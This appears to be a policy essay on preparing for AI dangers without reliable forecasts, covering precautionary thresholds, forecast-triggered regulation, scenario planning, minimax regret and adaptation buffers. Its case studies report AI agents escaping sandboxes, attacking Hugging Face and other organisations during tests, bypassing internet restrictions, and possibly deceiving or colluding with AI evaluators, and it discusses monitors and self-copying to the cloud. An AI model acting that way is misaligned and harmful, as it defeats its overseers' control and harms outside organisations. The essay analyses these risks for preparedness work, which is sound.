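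Whether a developer needs forecasts depends on the danger. To prevent criminals from misusing a model, the developer can finish it, test it thoroughly and then decide whether to release it. The developer needs no forecast for this as long as its testers are more skilled than the criminals and nobody steals the model. But if the danger is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, tests after training may come too late, because the developer may already be using the model internally.

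A developer should act no later than when a test gives a worrying result. To act earlier, the developer needs either a forecast or a rule that works without one.

### Acting on doubt

Under its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It applied this rule at the High level to ChatGPT agent for biology in July 2025 and to GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity in February 2026. METR's template contains the same rule, under which testers ask whether they can show that a model isn't dangerous.

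The most important case so far is GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, isolated the environments where it tested the model, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Monitors read the model's chain of thought and can interrupt risky actions. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later.

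The precaution was right in this case, but it can be worthwhile without being right often. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and testers flag every model for which they can't rule out danger. If that includes all the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones, then out of 100 models they would flag 10 dangerous ones and 27 harmless ones. Only 27% of the flagged models would be dangerous, but that is more than 20 times the break-even probability of 1.25% in the earlier example.

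False alarms cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, or $20 million for a model that costs $100 million to run. If monitoring prevented 80% of a $1 billion harm, it would be worth the expense whenever the probability of that harm was above 2.5%. These figures are only illustrative, but OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At that scale, even a small chance of harm would justify the cost.

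The rule leaves little time to prepare, because nobody can apply it until a model exists. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its plan before any of its models reached Critical, and promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the plan on 18 August, 12 days after it had decided that Astra might be at that level. OpenAI had tightened its controls by then, but it was still working out the rules for a model that might be Critical when it already had one. An attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models the month before had also prompted the rewrite.

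Everyone else had even less notice in practice. A company that read OpenAI's announcement on 7 August had less than four weeks to strengthen its own systems before the release. That is enough time to install overdue updates, but most organisations couldn't replace old software that quickly. They depended on OpenAI's safeguards, which could limit what people did with Astra but not with another developer's model of similar ability.

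The rule may also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. It had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the new model had crossed the threshold. If testers can no longer rule out a crossing for any model, every model will get the same classification, which won't help anyone decide which models need the most attention.

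### Regulation triggered by forecasts

The economist Jason Abaluck wants regulators to act on forecasts before a test finds a dangerous ability. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters, which he calls evaluators, with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If their combined estimate rose above a set level, the company would have to pause development. It could resume after a human audit if the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

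Every forecast would have to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck's example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 a year earlier without extra biological safeguards. For the incident to count, access to the model must have been a substantial cause.

Without the condition in that example, a forecast of disaster might be low only because everyone expects a regulator to step in, and the regulator might then see the low figure and do nothing. A forecast of what will happen if the company goes ahead avoids this problem. But, as Abaluck admits, it doesn't show whether a pause would help. The risk might be 5% if the company releases its model and 4% if it doesn't, because a rival is about to release a similar one.

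Inside access would help forecasters, since the expert panel in the last section couldn't see a result that METR already had. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, but AI forecasters could repeat that kind of investigation every day at every company.

Their accuracy is much less certain. Abaluck uses ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts on public questions, to show that the best language models have improved since 2024. He concludes that they now roughly match the median member of the public but remain behind superforecasters. This comparison is indirect because people answered the questions only in 2024, so Abaluck had to link those results to later ones through models tested in both periods. ForecastBench also doesn't measure how well a model forecasts from private code and research notes. He therefore wants to test the evaluators against human forecasters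 first, and to add superforecasters' predictions until the models are as accurate.

Even a long trial would leave the important forecasts unchecked. If regulators stop every release with a forecast risk above 2%, nobody finds out whether those forecasts were right. Small yearly risks also take decades to check, as with the epidemic estimates. Abaluck would test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and minor security incidents. These tests would expose a hopeless forecaster, but in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on long-term dangers. A good score on release dates may therefore be little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

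Frequent forecasts also create more chances for a false alarm. If six companies each have a 1% chance per month of crossing the line because of random forecast errors, the chance of at least one mistaken pause within a year is about 50%. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the forecast to stay high for several weeks, but they would lose some lead time.

Companies would have a strong incentive to keep their forecasts low. They might do so by taking more care, which is the purpose of the scheme, or by hiding information. Abaluck proposes audits, heavy fines, loss of the authorisation to train models and criminal charges for concealment. Staff who know what the evaluators read may still write more reassuring research notes, which would be hard to punish. AI models could also deceive the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck would use several evaluators of different origins and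 keep companies from knowing which ones, but he doubts that anyone can entirely prevent a model from hiding code.

The scheme also depends on secrecy, because a model built by one company could be reading a rival's code. The evaluators would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. The public would therefore see a company halt its work because of a probability that no outsider could check. Nobody has yet decided how high that probability must be to trigger a halt. Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but leaves the actual threshold to later work. Under the cost-loss rule, the threshold should be far lower than 10%.

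### Aid that arrives before the flood

Humanitarian agencies already release money based on forecasts. The Red Cross and the United Nations agree beforehand which forecast will trigger help, what the help will be and who will pay for it, so nobody has to debate these decisions as a flood approaches.

In July 2020, a UN emergency fund released about $5 million in response to forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh. Under the plan, a forecast more than a week ahead triggered preparations, and a second about five days ahead triggered the release of aid. As part of this aid, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 families. The economist Ashley Pople and her colleagues later compared families who had received the money with similar families who hadn't. Those who had received it were 36% less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood.

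Agencies accept that they will sometimes act on false alarms. Suppose each round of aid costs $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of losses if a flood comes. The scheme breaks even if one alarm in three is followed by a flood. The agency can tolerate more false alarms if it chooses aid that keeps some of its value when no flood comes. Cash is still useful to a poor family that isn't flooded, and water purification tablets can be stored for the next flood. If the aid keeps half its value after a false alarm, the scheme breaks even with one correct alarm in five.

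Regulators of AI would find this harder. Hydrologists can use decades of river records to work out how often an alarm will be wrong, and nobody can hide a flood from the gauges. Pausing AI development after a false alarm would also do much less good than giving out cash after one, although the company could use the time to improve its security.

The two triggers are easier to copy. They let an agency do the cheap, slow work based on an uncertain early forecast and save the expensive step for a later, better one. A developer could likewise start writing its safety rules and building its tests when a trend line suggested that a threshold was a year away, and stop a training run only when it had the test results. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High about seven months before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. If it had treated the High classification as a signal to write the rules for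 the Critical level, it would have had until August to finish them.

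## Preparing when there is no usable forecast

Forecast-based aid works for floods because people can forecast floods. For some dangers from AI, nobody has a forecast, or experts' probabilities differ so much that planners applying the cost-loss rule would prepare if they used the highest and wait if they used the lowest. Planners in other fields, such as Dutch flood protection and US defence, have long used methods that don't require agreement on a probability.

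### Testing a plan against many futures

Preparing for the most likely disaster can fail even when a disaster of that kind arrives. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the influenza plans had not allowed for its spread by people without symptoms.

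Robust decision-making starts with a plan instead of a forecast. The planner imagines many different futures, without having to decide how likely each one is, and checks how the plan would do in them. She looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan to deal with them, and tests it again.

Suppose a hospital worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and plans to install every security update within a week. Its staff describe eight futures by combining the answers to three questions: whether capable attackers are two months or a year away, whether the number of updates will double or rise tenfold, and whether the maker of the hospital's old scanners still issues updates. The plan works in only two of the eight futures. It fails in the four where the maker has stopped issuing updates, and in two more where the staff can't keep up with the updates.

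The staff therefore add to the plan. They will move the scanners to a network with no outside connection, and they will practise running the wards on paper to limit the damage if an attack gets through. The new plan works in every future where attackers are a year away. But moving the scanners takes four months, so if attackers are two months away and the maker has stopped issuing updates, the scanners will still be exposed. The staff can't find out which future is coming, but they can do the paper exercise first, because it takes only two weeks.

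Mengesha and colleagues have tried something similar for governments. They chose four dangers: AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each danger they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, which gave eight scenarios. This is meant to avoid the bias of a hand-picked list. For example, US emergency planners drew up 15 scenarios to work out what capabilities the country needed, and 12 involved terrorism.

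In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers in the cloud. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can see that someone would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. For each measure a government might take, the researchers asked whether it would help, whether the government could use it in time without preparation, and whether something else could replace it.

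Only 13 of 65 possible measures were rated, at most twice each, so the results are tentative. In most cases, the government could not have used the measure in time without earlier preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures strong enough to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%. A government could therefore begin with coordination before deciding what it fears most, but it would need other measures to end most of these crises.

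### Choosing the smallest possible regret

Testing a plan against many futures shows where it fails, but not how much to spend on fixing it. Planners can decide that with a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best option for that future. The planner works out each option's largest regret across all the futures considered, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

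Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 1,000, and preparing would cut the loss to 200. The table shows the total costs when preparing costs 10 and when it costs 900.

| Option | Total cost if the harm comes | Total cost if it doesn't | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, at a cost of 10 | 210 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 790 |
| Prepare, at a cost of 900 | 1,100 | 900 | 900 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

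Preparing saves a planner 800 if the harm comes. If preparing costs 10, she should prepare, because she wastes only 10 if the harm never comes, whereas waiting leaves her 790 worse off if it does. If preparing costs 900, she should wait, because preparing costs more than it saves even if the harm comes.

If preparing costs C, and C is below 800, the greatest regret from preparing is C and the greatest regret from waiting is 800 − C. Minimax regret therefore favours preparing only if C is below 400, which is half of the loss that preparing prevents. When there are only two possible futures, as here, this is the same answer that the cost-loss rule gives if the probability of the harm is 50%.

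Minimax regret can be very wasteful when a harm is unlikely. If preparing costs 300 and the true probability of the harm is 1%, following the rule means spending 300 to prevent an average loss of 8. The rule makes more sense when nobody can narrow down the probability and the precaution costs little compared with the loss.

The result also depends on which futures the planner includes. If she adds one in which the harm is a loss of a million and preparing prevents most of it, almost any precaution will look worthwhile. Leaving that future out amounts to judging it too unlikely to matter. She doesn't need to state a probability with this method, but she still has to judge which futures are credible and how large the loss would be in each.

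Insurers could help estimate the losses from an AI disaster. Under a US programme for terrorism insurance, the government describes an imaginary attack, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port, and asks insurers what they would lose. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes doing the same for AI. Insurers would have no past AI disasters to go by, so their first estimates would probably be rough. But rough figures are enough for minimax regret when the cost of preparing is far from half the loss it prevents.

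### Five versions of 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test policies against, and deliberately gives them no probabilities. The scenarios differ in what AI can do, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
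|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Losses in certain roles and sectors | Safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable losses | Safeguards struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Some losses, but many new roles | Systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread losses | Systems are generally safe |
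| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Widespread losses | Systems with concealed goals pose severe risks |

An official asks how a policy would do in each scenario. A small retraining scheme, for example, might suit Slow Burn but would be overwhelmed in Transformation Economy. AI outperforms human experts at cybersecurity even in the two scenarios where progress slows down, so a department can more easily justify improving its computer security without knowing which scenario is closest to the truth.

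Five scenarios can't cover every combination of uncertainties. For the first edition, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its staff removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition keeps broadly the same uncertainties. The office also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume people will use AI more as it gets more capable, which may be wrong.

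The number of possible scenarios grows very quickly as planners add detail. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which 14 features of the future could combine in more than 15 million ways. The researchers reduced these to four scenarios by surveying experts and grouping their forecasts, so the scenarios are only as good as the forecasts. Planners also need probabilities whenever no plan works in every scenario, because they then have to decide which scenarios matter more. Scenarios still help them work out which forecasts they need.

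### Imagining that the disaster has already happened

In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published one about an AI-assisted terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Co-author Stephen Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the aim was to help prevent such an attack, or at least to speed up an informed discussion afterwards so that it doesn't happen again.

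Casper finds it hard to say whether such an attack is possible now or still a few months away, but he thinks it is easier to foresee how one would happen. It would probably be a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and the attackers would probably use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Training away an open-weight model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars.

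These predictions are definite enough to act on. A company that controls all access to its model can screen requests, monitor conversations and ban suspicious users. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the model, so the most important decision about an open-weight model comes before its release.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a similar event, an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If the risk were the same every year, that would be 4 or 5% a year. Unlike the pre-mortem, this figure can help a planner decide how much to spend, but it doesn't help her identify which models to worry about, as the pre-mortem does.

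### Using the time before an ability spreads

A planner can also wait until a model first demonstrates a dangerous ability, then prepare before that ability becomes widely accessible. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an adaptation buffer (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends this approach as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands permanently.

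The planner then needs to estimate how long the ability will take to spread, but not when it will first appear. Spread is easier to estimate because it has happened many times before. Casper estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. Work on a safeguard that takes nine months to build would therefore have to start three months before the demonstration.

One reason to adapt to AI is that restricting its spread is difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort had some success because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas a model is a set of files that people can copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced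 AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling which systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them, and that it blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones. It recommends also reducing the harm an ability causes at a given level of spread.

Adaptation still depends on someone restricting access for a while. If the first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability published it immediately, there would be no buffer in which to adapt.

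### General resilience

Some preparations are useful whatever happens. Backup copies of a hospital's records help after a cyberattack, a fire or an employee's mistake, so the hospital doesn't need a forecast about AI to justify them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, favour this kind of resilience over attempts to keep powerful models away from dangerous people.

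William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, by contrast, think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Some of these decisions would concern technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated, so they want better decision-making in general as well as measures against particular dangers. They also argue that people can't leave all of these problems to future AI systems, because some problems will arise, and some opportunities to act will close, before those systems can help.

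These two pairs of writers disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but both want institutions that cope better with surprises. A planner who doesn't know which pair is right can start by improving institutions in this way. The two pairs would probably disagree about how much to spend on this and how urgent it is.

Resilience helps less when a harm moves faster than people can respond. In 2018, attackers took an average of 2.3 years to start exploiting a software vulnerability after it became public. By April 2026 the average was 20 hours, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so many others are less urgent. A hospital that installs updates within a week would have been very safe in 2018, but could now install one six days after attacks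 begin.

A harm can also be too large to recover from. Backups and spare hospital beds help after an attack that injures hundreds of people, but they would hardly matter in an epidemic that killed a large part of the population. If AI systems permanently took control, recovery would be impossible. Preparing for such harms has to mean mostly preventing them, for example by limiting what a system can access.

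*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls resilience and incident response necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but acknowledges that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this concern some support. Existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber scenarios. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, however, 12 of the 13 rated measures had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance of all 12 being ready would be only 28%.

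### Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which was a practical test of the adaptation buffer. People had foreseen the danger in general terms. An AI model first found a previously unknown software vulnerability in 2024. For most of 2025, developers reported such finds in ones or tens, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500.

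At the end of 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio observed that advanced models were now finding large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities (Goldstein, *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*). In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought experts together to discuss what governments and companies could do about AI and cybersecurity (FAS, 2026). The timing of Mythos Preview was harder to predict, since it came about seven months ahead of the trend.

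Parts of the response were already in place. Software companies had procedures for receiving private reports of vulnerabilities and issuing updates. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier models on its simulated network, so it could measure how much better the new one was. On 7 April, the day it announced the model, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar one.

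The preparations left gaps. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and 99% of them were still unfixed on 7 April, according to Goldstein. IAPS reports that the participants were mainly large technology companies, and that the major makers of equipment for power grids and water plants appeared to be missing. Anthropic promised $100 million in free use but only $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which millions of products depend on and volunteers often maintain.

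IAPS estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed updates at least once a month, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. An organisation that updates every three months would install updates only two or three times in seven months, and could fix only the vulnerabilities that had patches by then.

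The head start over American rivals was shorter. Goldstein cites reports in April that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed as Critical for cybersecurity, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could still restrict what people did with Astra, so the buffer, in Toner's sense, had not ended. The danger is greater once anyone can download such a model. Casper expects that around Christmas an open model will match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than Mythos Preview.

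The restriction gave defenders several months without anyone having to forecast when the model would arrive. Nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. IAPS wants the US government to set up a bureau of cyber statistics, partly because officials can't tell whether new AI abilities lead to more incidents.

### Hugging Face: a pause after the damage

The July attack on Hugging Face allowed much less time. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

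The general danger was well known. Goldstein reports that in April, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and connected to the internet. Narayanan had already advised developers to assume that every model can escape. It would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would join in.

OpenAI had prepared by isolating the test environment, but the isolation failed, and the company had to improvise the rest of its response. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, tightened its monitoring, and began to rewrite its safety plan. METR and Redwood Research investigated from outside, and their reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

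Anyone with the authority to stop a training run can do so without a forecast, and OpenAI had that authority. But the pause could only prevent further attacks, because the first one was over before OpenAI knew about it.

Even with the new safeguards in place, an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then paused training and much other work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that the escape triggered the pause, whereas the Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

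Five days before the September escape, Blanchette and Vaast, in *Cyber attacks?*, criticised the habit of fixing each failure after it happens. They want companies to use any slowdown in AI development to practise imagining unlikely but serious failures, and to make this part of testing. This resembles a pre-mortem. Someone who had imagined in June that a test would end in an attack on another company might have asked who would notice, how quickly OpenAI could trace it, and who could shut down every agent at once.

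Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical about how new the danger is. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It argues that new risks usually look much like old ones, and that the necessary measures are more readily available and less sweeping than either alarmed or dismissive people think. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view. Isolating a dangerous program is one of the oldest precautions in computer security, and OpenAI knew it was necessary. But isolation failed against hundreds of capable agents, so a familiar measure may need much more testing than it used to.

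### The price of having no forecast

A planner without forecasts may prepare for the wrong danger. Suppose ten dangers look equally plausible, one of them will happen, and the budget covers two. She has a one in five chance of covering the right one. A reliable forecast that ruled out six of the ten would raise that to one in two. Mengesha and colleagues warn that governments without a systematic method tend to react to whichever risk is currently getting attention. After the events of 2026, that risk is likely to be cyberattacks, and governments could neglect biological defences.

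Measures that take years also start late. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a defence takes three years to build, an official who waits for the danger to appear in the assessment will finish at least a year late. Replacing old industrial equipment or rewriting widely used software can easily take three years, and few organisations will pay for it because of an imagined scenario.

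Overreacting can be harmful too. OpenAI could not predict which of its training runs were likely to cause trouble in September, so it stopped much more instead of pausing only those. A government could similarly restrict useful and harmless systems along with dangerous ones, and the history of nuclear controls suggests that such a policy could do a lot of harm and last for decades.

Anyone who waits for a demonstration depends on the developer to announce it. IAPS notes that most assessments of AI's cyber abilities, including those of Mythos Preview, rely mainly on what developers report. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. If Anthropic had detected and announced the first break-in promptly, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before July.

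Secrecy also shortens the adaptation buffer. If open models are six months behind and a developer keeps a new ability secret for three months, everyone else has only three months to adapt. IAPS therefore wants the US government to be able to test models itself, so that officials don't have to wait for a company's announcement.
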